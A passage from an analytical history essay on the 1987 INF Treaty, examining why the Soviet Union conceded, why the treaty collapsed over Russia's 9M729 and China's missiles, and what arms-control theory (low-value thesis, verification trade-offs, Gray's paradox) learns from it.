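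Pressure from the deployments also explains some concessions better than others. The American draft treaty of March 1987 would have removed all INF missiles from Europe while letting each side keep 100 warheads elsewhere. Gorbachev did not need to give up his last 100 warheads to get the Pershings out of Germany, though doing so also removed the 100 the Americans could have kept at home.

### The economy

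Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the arms race was overloading the Soviet economy. In Chernyaev's notes, which Holloway quotes, he warned that the country would "be drawn into an arms race that is beyond our strength". Gorbachev was trying to persuade colleagues to accept concessions and may have exaggerated, but he had little reason to invent an economic problem they could all see. Aspen Institute Central Europe's *The Father of Perestroika* adds that oil, the main source of hard currency, fell from $35 a barrel in 1980 to less than $10 in 1986.

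The INF Treaty saved little money, which weakens the economic explanation. The Soviet Union had already paid for most of the missiles, and destroying them was a further cost. Savranskaya and Blanton note that the SS-23 was expensive to scrap. The timing doesn't fit very well either. The worst of the fall in oil prices came in 1986, after Gorbachev had already dropped the demand to count British and French forces and proposed to clear Europe of intermediate-range missiles.

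The economic argument works better if the treaty was a means to larger aims. Gorbachev hoped to follow it in 1988 with a treaty halving long-range weapons, and he feared a second, more expensive arms race over SDI. A leader with those aims might well give up the SS-20 to keep the negotiations alive. But economic weakness did not dictate that choice, because a different leader facing the same weakness could have wanted only a pause before rebuilding Soviet power. Robert Gates, deputy director of the CIA, attributed that plan to Gorbachev himself, writing in November 1987 that he wanted only a "breathing space" before Soviet power began growing again.

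### New thinking

Gorbachev and his allies called their approach to foreign policy "new thinking". In military matters, it meant that the Soviet Union could not make itself safe by frightening other countries, and that it needed only enough weapons to defend itself, not as many as all its possible enemies combined. Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo, "We can no longer treat our security from a purely arithmetical standpoint."

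The best evidence for this explanation is how many missiles each country had to destroy under the treaty. Earlier Soviet negotiators had counted every British submarine missile and American aircraft within reach of Soviet territory. Gorbachev accepted a treaty under which he destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the Americans, while the British and French destroyed none. His remark that war with Britain or France was impossible explains why he could accept these terms. He did not need to match missiles he believed nobody would fire. After the January 1986 plan, Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev was taking a risk he knew to be no risk, "because no one will attack us even if we disarm totally".

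New thinking also explains the concessions that the generals opposed. Many officers were glad to trade the SS-20 for the Pershing II, so a more conventional leader might have made that bargain. It is much harder to imagine Andropov or Chernenko giving up the SS-23 without the General Staff's knowledge.

Some of the new ideas, however, predated Gorbachev. Soviet planners had privately concluded in the 1970s that nuclear war in Europe would be useless to them, and the General Staff wrote the abolition plan. Gorbachev was not a radical when he took office. Savranskaya and Blanton, citing the political scientist Janice Gross Stein, describe him as learning by trial and error, from advisers and from meetings abroad. If so, his new thinking was partly a response to the failed negotiations and NATO's missiles, which makes it difficult to treat ideas and pressure as separate causes.

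The nuclear accident at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 may have strengthened Gorbachev's views on nuclear war. An accident at one reactor had overwhelmed Soviet emergency services, and leaders who had thought about nuclear war in the abstract had to evacuate contaminated towns. In a television address on 14 May, Gorbachev presented the accident as a warning of what nuclear war would mean, extended the Soviet pause in nuclear tests until August, and offered to meet Reagan.

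Chernobyl cannot explain the basic offer, though, because Gorbachev had proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in Europe more than three months before the accident. The accident also does not appear in the record of the decisive Politburo meeting in February 1987, where members worried about the French, the Pershings and public opinion. It probably made Gorbachev more determined to continue a policy he had already chosen.

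### Protesters, scientists and visitors

The peace movement's clearest success came in 1981, when it helped to push the Reagan administration into proposing the "zero option" on intermediate-range missiles. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* argues that the administration adapted its policy to the antinuclear mood even as it fought the movement's own proposals in Congress. The 1981 proposal gave Gorbachev a simpler offer to accept than he would otherwise have had.

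Protest explains the Soviet change of mind less well. The demonstrations peaked before the missiles arrived and failed to stop them, and the movement was losing strength by 1984, before Moscow conceded anything. The protests may even have delayed the treaty by encouraging Soviet leaders to think they could get rid of the missiles without giving anything up. After 1985 public opinion influenced Moscow more indirectly. In the Politburo's discussion of the package, several speakers asked what the decision would do for the Soviet image in Western Europe. The decision was improving that image by the end of the year, when an American official reported to the White House that people in Britain, West Germany, Italy and France viewed Gorbachev more favourably than Reagan.

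Small groups of experts probably had more influence on particular decisions. The physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev did not believe that SDI would work, and helped to persuade Gorbachev to fear it less. In early 1987 Andrei Sakharov, a dissident physicist who had just returned from internal exile, told an international forum in Moscow that the two sides should settle INF separately if necessary. Frances FitzGerald, a historian of SDI, credits his speech with ending Soviet insistence on the package, but Savranskaya and Blanton find other people more prominent in Gorbachev's papers.

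One of the most useful contacts was with a delegation from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy association, which visited Moscow in the first week of February 1987. Its members, who were not peace activists, included Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state Cyrus Vance and Jeane Kirkpatrick. Akhromeyev told them that the package must stay together. They replied that the talks would make no progress unless it was split up, and several said they disliked the idea of abolishing nuclear weapons anyway. Three weeks later, Yakovlev's memorandum analyzed the visit and recommended splitting up the package, as the Americans had said was necessary.

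The visitors supplied information and perhaps the occasion for a treaty, but they are less likely to have created the wish for one. Yakovlev wanted to know what would work in Washington because Gorbachev already wanted an agreement.

### Did Reagan change?

Bohlen and colleagues write that Reagan showed far more interest in reducing nuclear arms in his second term than in his first. In some ways, his opportunities changed more than he did. According to the National Security Archive's *Gorbachev File* (2016), he had complained in his diary that he had been trying for four years to meet a Soviet leader. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985.

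The meetings did change how Gorbachev saw Reagan. He had thought Reagan was a spokesman for the arms industry, but at Geneva in November 1985 he found that Reagan hated nuclear weapons and had to answer to voters. *Geneva to Moscow*, a history of the four summits between 1985 and 1988, gives much of the credit to trust between the two men, who often defied their more hawkish advisers.

Trust developed unevenly. On the flight home from Reykjavik, Gorbachev said that he understood Reagan's difficulties and was more optimistic than before. Two days after the summit, he told the Politburo that Reagan had shown "extreme primitivism, a caveman outlook and intellectual impotence". His description of the summit as a breakthrough suggests that he was partly playing to his audience.

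The main objection to explaining the treaty by a change in Reagan is that the American position on INF had moved so little. Moscow accepted the 1981 zero option with additions, most of them unfavorable to the Soviet side, and got no limits on SDI. Something had to change in Moscow first. Reagan's contribution was to accept the deal once Moscow agreed to his terms, which many in his party and his own Pentagon would not have done.

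### What the comparison of 1983 with 1987 can show

Comparing 1983 with 1987 suggests that politics, rather than the value of the weapons, decided the matter, though the comparison may mislead. The missiles in dispute were largely the same types, and the SS-20 had not become less accurate or the Pershing II slower. But Moscow had different leaders, and the tone of its relations with Washington had changed.

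Between 1983 and 1987, Moscow gained a new leader, but the American missiles also arrived. In early November 1983 it could still hope to avoid facing any Pershing IIs, and by 1987 it faced 108 of them on launchers. Comparing the two years is therefore not enough on its own to separate the effect of the new leader from that of the missiles.

From November 1983 to March 1985, NATO's missiles were arriving while Andropov and then Chernenko led the Soviet Union. Moscow returned to the talks in that period but made no concessions. The concessions began seven months after Gorbachev took over. This suggests, though only weakly, that the deployments were not enough by themselves. Sixteen months is a short period, both earlier leaders were dying for much of it, and NATO was still adding missiles.

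Gorbachev was never in power without American missiles in Europe, so we can only infer what he would have done in their absence. In December 1988 he announced large cuts in conventional forces without asking for anything in return, so he was capable of disarming unilaterally. But in February 1987 he still thought of the SS-20s as something to trade, and asked whether he could "sell" them for an agreement on Afghanistan, so he probably would not have scrapped them all for nothing.

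The most plausible explanation is that NATO now had missiles it could remove in exchange, and Gorbachev was willing to make concessions his predecessors would have thought absurd. Economic strain made him more eager for a deal. I put less weight on Chernobyl and the protests of the early 1980s because they fit the timing of the Soviet concessions poorly.

### Which came first, the treaty or the thaw?

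If deep cooperation needs a thaw, relations between the rivals should have improved broadly before the treaty. A new leader with new ideas is not enough to count as a thaw.

Relations had improved somewhat. Reagan and Gorbachev had met twice, and Moscow had released several prominent dissidents, although the first releases were conditions for a meeting rather than gestures of goodwill. Savranskaya and Blanton go further, arguing that by early 1987 the two summits had begun to replace the Soviet sense of threat with trust.

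According to the Politburo notes from that February, Gorbachev said of the United States, "The sole interest of that state is power," and told his colleagues to expect the competition to continue even if arms reductions succeeded. Ending the confrontation, which he called the central issue of Soviet foreign policy, was still a goal.

Relations were often bad at the time of the main concessions. After Reykjavik, Washington expelled a large group of Soviet diplomats. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting Minutes of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* record an angry session on 22 October 1986 at which Gorbachev decided to respond by withdrawing some 250 Soviet employees from American missions. In April 1987, as Shultz prepared to go to Moscow, the Senate urged him to stay at home because of accusations that Marine guards had let Soviet spies into the American embassy. The guards' confessions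 later turned out to be false. Reagan described relations that week as "proceeding" and said there was no great cause for excitement or alarm.

Reagan's orders for the December summit suggest that he did not think the Cold War was over. He instructed that the meeting must not get in the way of a strong defence budget, SDI or American support for anticommunist fighters abroad.

Most of the events that people now associate with the end of the Cold War came after the signing:

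- In February 1988 Gorbachev publicly announced the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and the last Soviet troops left a year later.
- In May 1988 Reagan stood in Red Square and took back his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire".
- In December 1988 Gorbachev announced the cuts in conventional forces at the United Nations.
- In November 1989 the Berlin Wall fell.

Moscow announced its withdrawal from Afghanistan after the treaty, but the Politburo had already agreed privately in November 1986 to leave within about two years. Washington could not count on a withdrawal, and Gates still assumed in a November 1987 memorandum that Moscow was committed to its clients in the Third World.

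The agreement did not require a full thaw. The two governments reached it while each still saw the other as a dangerous competitor, and while much of the American government thought Gorbachev was playing for time. But the Soviet Union did first have a leader who wanted a thaw and was prepared to make concessions to get one. That condition is easier to meet than a full thaw, though still demanding.

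The treaty may also have helped to produce the thaw. Gorbachev told the Politburo on 17 December 1987 that the whole development of relations with the United States had depended on settling the INF question. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet attitude to inspection became a symbol of trust and made further agreements possible. The National Security Archive's *Last Superpower Summits* (2017) describes a book by Savranskaya and Blanton which argues that the summits as a whole sharply reduced both sides' sense of threat. At the Washington summit, Akhromeyev, who had spent his career preparing to fight NATO, discussed exchanges of basketball teams and military bands with the American chiefs of staff.

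Gates could discount Gorbachev's speeches as tactics, but the destruction of 654 SS-20s, most of them in front of American inspectors, may have been harder to dismiss. A government planning to resume the contest would have been foolish to give up so many missiles just for appearances.

Sceptics such as Colin Gray deny that arms control improves relations. Their best evidence comes from the 1970s, when the two powers signed a series of agreements and détente collapsed anyway. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979, and Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December. The sceptics can also argue that relations improved in 1988 and 1989 because Gorbachev wanted to end the confrontation, which led him to sign the INF Treaty, withdraw from Afghanistan and refuse to send tanks to save the governments of Eastern Europe.

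This objection is serious, and the order of events does not refute it, since a treaty can come before a thaw without causing it. It is probably right about the fall of the Berlin Wall, which had much more to do with East Germans than with missiles. It is less convincing about American opinion. SALT II let both sides keep large and modern forces, so Washington could learn little about Moscow's intentions from its signature. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy missiles it had only just built, and a week after the signing a Washington Post poll found that 65 per cent of Americans had a favourable impression of Gorbachev.

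## Why did the treaty end, and what has followed?

The treaty stayed in force for more than 27 years after the Soviet Union dissolved. The United States regarded twelve of the former Soviet republics as successors to the Soviet Union, but only six had sites to inspect. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took an active part in carrying out the treaty. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, with one site each, mostly left the work to the other four.

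The right to inspect expired in May 2001, but the ban continued. From then on, each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to tell whether the other was complying.

### Russian doubts

By March 2005 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had sounded out his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, about a possible Russian withdrawal from the treaty, according to *How the INF Treaty died*, an annotated timeline by Arms Control Wonk. In 2007 Ivanov raised the idea with Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, and said that Russia wanted the banned missiles to counter Iran, Pakistan and China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, which cites Gates's memoir.

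Ivanov complained that Russia and the United States were the only countries that could not have such missiles. The restriction was harder on Russia, because several countries near its borders had them and none near the United States did. In 2007 President Vladimir Putin made a similar complaint and threatened to leave the treaty over an American plan to put missile interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. Leaving would have let Russia build missiles to hit those sites.

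That year Russia proposed at the United Nations that every country with INF missiles join the ban. The United States supported the idea in a joint statement, but no other country joined.

### The 9M729

In July 2014 the US government publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile. Daniel Coats, then director of national intelligence, gave the fullest public account of the charge in a briefing his office published in late 2018. He said Russia had probably begun developing the missile, the 9M729, in secret by the mid-2000s.

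According to Coats, Russia exploited the exemption that let each side test naval missiles from a fixed launcher on land. It first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a missile meant for ships. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres, which would have been legal for a short-range missile. By combining the two kinds of test, Russia developed a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range. By late 2018 it had several battalions of them.

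This also helps to explain why Washington was slow to react. The tests began in 2008, but American officials did not tell Congress about them until 2011, or Moscow until 2013. Some Republicans suspected the Obama administration of hiding the tests until the Senate had approved New START, a treaty on long-range weapons, in 2010. Christopher Ford, a Senate staff member who later handled the dispute for the Trump administration, is no admirer of Obama's policy, but he writes in *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts* (2025) that people who worked on the intelligence told him it had simply taken a long time to analyse.

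Russia denied that the missile existed until November 2017, when Ford published its Russian name. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, then acknowledged the missile but said it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at its maximum range. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers the missile's canister and said the 9M729 was longer than a similar, permitted missile because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away. Their decision was reasonable, since the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out, and nobody can determine that from a canister.

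The American evidence is still mostly secret, but the charge that Russia's 9M729 missile broke the treaty is probably true. Britain, which saw all the intelligence, agreed first. France and Germany took much longer, and Ford recalls the French hinting that they might agree if Washington let them into its closest intelligence-sharing group. In December 2018 all of NATO endorsed the charge. Russia never explained the long flights from the fixed launcher. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had been firing 9M729s at his country, and Ukrainian officials put one flight at more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but that distance is far beyond the range Russia had claimed.

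### Russia's counter-charges

Russia accused the United States of three violations of its own:

- The United States tested its missile defences against target rockets such as the Hera, which flew about 1,000 kilometres. Washington replied that the Hera was a research booster and not a weapon.
- Armed American drones could fly more than 500 kilometres. The Russian arms control expert Alexey Arbatov accepts in *The Danger of Withdrawing From the INF Treaty* (2018) that long-range drones fit the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. He adds that they return to base, so they are more like aircraft.
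- An American missile defence base in Romania used the Mk 41 launcher, which on warships also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles. Washington said that the base complied with the treaty.

The complaint about Romania was the most serious, because the treaty banned launchers as well as missiles. Arbatov thought experts could have settled all these disputes fairly quickly. The Americans could have used a visibly different launcher or let Russian inspectors look inside the existing ones, and Russia could have let American inspectors measure the 9M729's launch tubes.

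Russia proposed something similar in Geneva on 15 January 2019, offering to display the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the United States showed that the Romanian launchers could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting facilities. Under the treaty, one test at a banned range was enough to outlaw every missile of that type, so accepting a demonstration would have meant overlooking the earlier tests.

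### Would longer inspections have helped?

Christopher Blair and Joshua Schwartz argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) that on-site inspectors could have made Russia's breach harder to deny and might even have deterred it. Nelson (2019) argues in *The death of the INF Treaty has lessons for arms control* that states increasingly value arms control for the information it gives them, so the treaty was worth less to both sides after inspections ended in 2001.

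The old inspections would probably not have caught the 9M729. They covered only declared sites, and the Americans had watched the gates of only one plant, Votkinsk. Coats named a different organisation, Novator, as the missile's developer. To find the missile on the ground, inspectors would have needed the broader rights that Washington had stopped asking for in 1987.

### The American withdrawal

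In 2017 the Trump administration tried to give Russia a reason to comply with the treaty. It authorised research on an American INF missile with a conventional warhead, but not the flight tests that the treaty banned. Ford explained the plan to the Russian ambassador that November. The administration also restricted exports to two Russian companies involved in making the 9M729, and said it would lift the restrictions and stop the research if Russia complied. In early 2018 it announced a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines and said it might reconsider if Russia returned to compliance and cut its shorter-range nuclear weapons. The announcement cited NATO's deployments of the 1980s as the model.

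This time the pressure on Russia failed. The American missiles were still only planned, whereas the Pershing IIs had been in West Germany for more than three years when Gorbachev agreed to a separate deal. The administration also gave the approach less than a year before President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and China's absence from it. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, Putin suspended Russia's participation the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched Tomahawk.

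### Why the missiles had become more valuable

In 1987 almost everyone thought of INF missiles as nuclear weapons. By the 2000s satellite navigation had made conventional warheads much more useful.

A conventional warhead has to land much closer to its target than a nuclear one to do the same damage. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its energy. An SS-20 warhead had the force of about 150,000 tonnes of TNT, some 300,000 times that of a half-tonne conventional warhead, so it could do the same damage from about 67 times as far away. By this rough calculation, the SS-20 could miss an airfield building by 300 metres and still destroy it, but a conventional warhead would have to land within about 4.5 metres to hit it as hard. Soviet designers could not achieve that accuracy in the 1970s, though modern cruise missiles can come close.

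A government can also use a conventional missile without starting a nuclear war. Long-range nuclear weapons are therefore a poor substitute for conventional missiles, although they could cover most of the SS-20's targets.

Russia's geography had changed too. Soviet short-range missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia had been able to threaten NATO. After 1991 Russia's border was much further east, and NATO later expanded towards it. From the Russian mainland, a missile limited to 500 kilometres could no longer reach most of the alliance's bases, but one with a range of 2,000 kilometres could reach Germany.

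James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, nevertheless said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". Russia could already reach the same targets legally. In October 2015 its ships in the Caspian Sea had fired cruise missiles at Syria from more than 1,500 kilometres away. But Coats described the new missiles as "relatively low-cost and survivable". They are launched from lorries, which cost far less than warships and are easier to hide. He also pointed out that using them would save Russia's naval and long-range weapons for other targets.

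### China's missiles

China had never joined the treaty. Blair and Schwartz estimate that by 2018 about 95 per cent of China's missiles would have broken the treaty's rules. One of them, the DF-26, could fly 4,000 kilometres and reach the American bases on Guam.

The treaty allowed the United States to counter Chinese missiles from ships and aircraft. But ships and aircraft are expensive and are targets for those missiles, so ground launchers hidden on allied islands became more attractive to American planners.

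China had little reason to join. It would have had to destroy almost its whole missile force, while the United States and Russia had already scrapped their missiles of the banned types and had nothing comparable to offer in return. The ban also would not have covered American naval and air-launched missiles.

### Since 2019

After the treaty ended, Putin said Russia would not deploy INF missiles in any region unless the United States did so there first. NATO rejected this as not credible because Russia had already deployed 9M729 missiles. The US Army introduced the Typhon, a ground launcher that can fire Tomahawks, in 2023 and sent a battery to the Philippines in 2024. On 4 August 2025, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium and blamed American deployments in Europe and Asia.

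By then, Russia had used a new missile with a range the treaty had banned. In November 2024 it fired the Oreshnik, carrying several conventional warheads, at a factory in Ukraine. Lewis and Stein (2024), in the podcast *The Oreshnik IRBM*, describe this as apparently the first use of an intermediate-range ballistic missile in war.

The Oreshnik is related to the RS-26, a missile that showed a gap in the treaty's rules. A single flight beyond 5,500 kilometres put a missile outside the ban, a gap that American senators had spotted in 1988 and the chief US negotiator, Maynard Glitman, had confirmed. Russia flew the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres in May 2012, just far enough to count as intercontinental. It then tested the missile twice over about 2,050 kilometres, and the United States never called the RS-26 a violation.

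In December 2025 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine said that Russia had almost finished moving Oreshnik missiles to Belarus. According to *The Bear With The Bomb* (Loss and Westgaard, 2026), Russia moved some nuclear warheads there in May 2026. Russia may have few of these missiles. *Oreshnik* (Stavrou, 2026), an article on a Greek defence website, repeats a claim that only one was left in stock, but this is weak evidence.

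Washington announced in 2024 that it would temporarily station Tomahawks and other conventional missiles in Germany. In July 2026 Germany agreed to buy its own Tomahawks, as Bulleri (2026) reported in *Deutschland kauft Tomahawk-Marschflugkörper in den USA*. Germany also plans long-range missiles with Britain and France, which Russia calls a direct threat, according to Fenin (2026) in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. Most of Europe's new missiles are due in 2027 or later, according to YAC News' *NATO plans deep strikes on Russian bases and factories if attacked* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

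New START expired in February 2026, so no treaty now limits American or Russian nuclear forces. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than the other two (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The next day Ryabkov said there was no reason to expect formal talks on nuclear arms, whether between two countries or three (Kommersant, *Ryabkov*, 2026). European governments may be more interested. Earlier that month the Financial Times reported that they might return to talks with Russia about not deploying missiles, according to the Russian news site Moskva 24 (2026).

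### Relations, military value or China?

Arbatov thought the main obstacles to saving the treaty were political, including the generally hostile relationship between the two countries. His view explains the failure to repair it quite well. In March 1990 the two governments settled the Votkinsk scanner dispute in five days of talks, but in 2016 and 2017 the treaty's commission met twice about the 9M729 without resolving the issue. The comparison is imperfect, because a banned missile is much more serious than a disputed procedure.

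Bad relations are a less convincing reason for the violation. Russia began developing the missile years before it seized Crimea in 2014, and was testing it while negotiating New START, which it signed in 2010. If hostility alone had turned Moscow against arms control, it would have had little reason to sign a new treaty on long-range weapons while breaking the one on INF missiles. Russia's growing need for INF missiles better explains why it treated the two treaties differently. However, relations were already getting worse in the mid-2000s, which was part of the reason Russia wanted to threaten bases in Poland.

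China's absence from the treaty better explains why the United States left than why Russia violated it. Ivanov named China in 2007, but Coats judged that Russia had designed its new missiles to hit targets in Europe. The United States, by contrast, sent its first overseas Typhon launcher to the Philippines. But Washington had watched China's missile force grow for years without leaving the treaty, and until October 2018 its stated policy was to bring Russia back into compliance. Trump might have left over China alone, but the Russian violation gave him a legal case and NATO's support.

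China was also outside the treaty in 1987, but the two superpowers signed it anyway. The size and accuracy of China's missiles had changed since then, so the argument about China is partly about military value.

Russia probably broke the treaty because it wanted cheap, accurate missiles to use against NATO, and the United States probably left because of the breach and its own growing need for such missiles in Asia. Mutual hostility then made a compromise much harder. Russia's motive is the least certain part of this account, because historians can read what the Politburo said about the SS-20 in February 1987 but have no comparable record of why the Kremlin approved the 9M729.

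## Does the treaty refute the claim that rivals give up only weapons of little value?

The treaty refutes the low-value thesis in its simplest form. But people who hold the thesis can mean three different things, and the INF record bears on each of them differently:

- *Low value is necessary.* Rivals agree to limit a weapon only if it is not much use. If "use" means what the weapon can do, the SS-20 and the Pershing II are clear counter-examples.
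- *Low value makes agreement likelier.* Lamberth and Scharre hold this version, which one treaty can weaken only slightly. They also think a state may want to limit a weapon it finds destabilising, because the weapon could start a costly arms race or tempt someone to strike first. Soviet leaders saw the Pershing II in much that way.
- *Low marginal value is necessary.* Rivals may give up a formidable weapon, but only if their other forces can do most of its job.

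The claim that rivals give up only weapons of little marginal value is the hardest to test. It fits the GLCM and the SS-20s aimed at Europe fairly well, since both sides had other ways to hit most of the same targets. It fits the SS-20s facing China and the SS-23 less well. The most likely exception, though a small one, is the Pershing II, for which NATO had no good substitute.

A defender of the thesis could reply that Gorbachev and Reagan would have kept these missiles if they had valued them. That reply makes the thesis true by definition, so no treaty could count against it. To test the thesis, we have to judge a weapon's value from evidence other than whether it was given up, such as its performance, the available substitutes and what officers said about it.

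### A condition for agreement

A government deciding whether to give up a weapon weighs more than the weapon's value. Put simply, it gains from an agreement if

T + P > V + E + C

where:

- T is what it gains when the other side's threat disappears
- P is the political and economic benefit, such as money saved or calmer allies
- V is the marginal military value of its own missiles
- E is the cost of exposing its bases and factories to inspectors
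- C is the expected cost of cheating: the probability that the other side cheats undetected, multiplied by the harm this would do.

Both governments have to meet the condition, and each compares the agreement with what it expects to happen without it. The numbers below are invented and only show how the terms combine for one side.

| Situation | T | P | V | E | C | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
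| Hostile relations, and an even chance that protest will stop the other side's missiles anyway | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | −6 |
| Hostile relations, with the other side's missiles in place | 8 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Relations start to ease, with the missiles in place | 8 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| Close friends | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| A low-value weapon, hostile relations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 | −2.2 |

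The first situation resembles Moscow's in early 1983. T doubles once the missiles arrive, because until then protest might stop them without Moscow giving up anything.

The government values its own missiles at 6 in both the second and third rows. The result changes because better relations bring larger political benefits, make inspectors less worrying and halve the chance of cheating. Better relations can therefore lead a government to trade away a weapon it still values just as much. In practice they would probably lower T and V as well, since people who expect peace worry less about missiles on either side. Gorbachev, for example, remarked that there would be no war with Britain or France.

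Even without a thaw, the government would gain from an agreement if the other side's missiles were frightening enough to raise T to 11.

The last row shows that a weapon's low value is not enough for agreement either. Removing a weapon nobody fears brings little benefit, and inspection is as burdensome as before. This may be why the Cold War bans on marginal weapons did not require intrusive inspections on the parties' own soil. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and those under the Antarctic Treaty took place in Antarctica.

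Suppose next that each side's missiles harm the other exactly as much as they help their owner. Then each side's T equals the other's V. If we add the two governments' conditions together, the military terms cancel out, leaving

P₁ + P₂ > E₁ + E₂ + C₁ + C₂

In a balanced swap, it does not matter whether the missiles are worth a little or a lot. Each government still needs a fair share of the gains, which is difficult when one side has far more to destroy. A swap becomes more attractive if a missile frightens the opponent more than it helps its owner. This can happen when the missile might panic the opponent into shooting first, because that endangers the owner too.

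### Why inspection can prevent agreement

The more inspectors see, the harder it is to cheat, but the more they also learn about whatever the treaty doesn't cover. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control.

Arms races are expensive, so most rivals should be able to find limits that leave both better off. When they don't, the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can always prove that it is complying by opening its territory to inspectors. They argue that states refuse because inspectors checking a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

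In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other can watch it. Leaving out their discount on future gains, the first state will keep an agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the state can lose if the agreement collapses, G is what it gains from a successful programme, and k is what the programme costs.

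In another invented example, S is 5, G is 20, k is 0.5 and the chance of success is 10 per cent. The agreement holds if the other side has at least a 22 per cent chance of catching an unfinished programme. If the state can build the weapon faster, so that its chance of success is 20 per cent, the required chance of detection rises to about 63 per cent. If instead the weapon is more valuable, with G at 30, the required chance is 44 per cent. Valuable weapons are therefore harder to limit in this model because they need closer monitoring, which helps explain why agreement is more likely when a weapon has little value.

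Monitoring also has an upper limit. A state will not admit inspectors if they would learn so much that their own government would do better by attacking or building up its forces. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe, no agreement is possible. But Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always agree to limit even a very valuable weapon, however great the temptation to cheat.

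Some of their best evidence comes from the years between the world wars. The naval powers agreed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 to limit large warships, among their most valuable weapons. These ships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. The same governments could not agree on armies or aircraft. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, and only inspectors could have checked for this. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because the Admiralty feared they would discover how far British stocks of war material had run down.

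Coe and Vaynman also test their theory on the INF talks. In their account, the talks of 1980–83 stalled partly because the United States demanded inspections that were too broad, and agreement became possible once narrower access and the Votkinsk scanner had reduced the risk to both sides' secrets. Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. When Marshal Akhromeyev objected at a Politburo meeting in August 1986 that inspectors would see how disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were, the civilians overruled him.

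This explains well how the two sides finished the treaty, but not why Moscow wanted one. Washington dropped its broadest inspection demands only after Gorbachev had conceded nearly everything else, and the Soviets walked out of the talks in 1983 over the Pershing IIs, not inspections.

Other writers see the same gap in the theory. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that before asking how to enforce an agreement, we should ask whether the adversaries will negotiate at all. Daley (2026) uses Coe and Vaynman's argument in *Proving the Negative* but warns that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

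Governments also judge partly on political grounds how much harm it would do to expose their secrets to a rival. Soviet factories held much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983, but Gorbachev was less worried than earlier Soviet leaders about Americans seeing them.

### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray thought political relations decide nearly everything. His paradox, from *House of Cards*, is that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant" (quoted in Payne 2020, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control*). Hostility makes states need limits on their weapons, but it also makes them refuse those limits. Once they are friends, they can agree easily but have little reason to. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, points out that the United States neither wants nor needs such treaties with Britain or France.

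In the condition above, hostility raises the value a government places on its own weapons, its fear of inspectors and the amount of cheating it expects. Friendship removes these obstacles, but it also removes most of the threat that made an agreement worth having, so the close friends in the table gain only 1.

The timing of the big treaties gives Gray a good deal of support. In a 2021 brief for CSBA, a Washington think tank, Eric Edelman writes that many arms controllers remember roughly 1988 to 1998 as a "golden era", and that agreement became relatively easy once the ideological contest with the Soviet Union ended. Payne adds that even Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, thought the political relationship drove arms control much more than the reverse.

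The INF Treaty fits the paradox badly because Reagan and Gorbachev signed it four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. Payne says that political relations largely frustrated American hopes of making nuclear forces more stable until the collapse, when those relations improved dramatically.

One reply from Gray's defenders is that politics did change first, in Moscow. This is true, but the reply weakens Gray's paradox considerably, because a new leader on one side is far less than an end to the rivalry.

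The other reply is that the treaty was unimportant because both sides kept their long-range weapons. This is hard to reconcile with General Rogers's fear that the treaty would make Europe safe for conventional war. It could also make the paradox impossible to test, if any agreement counts as unimportant simply because rivals managed to reach it.

The paradox also leaves out relationships between hostility and friendship. Rivals can fear each other's weapons enough to want them gone and still trust each other enough to allow some inspection, as in the third row of the table.

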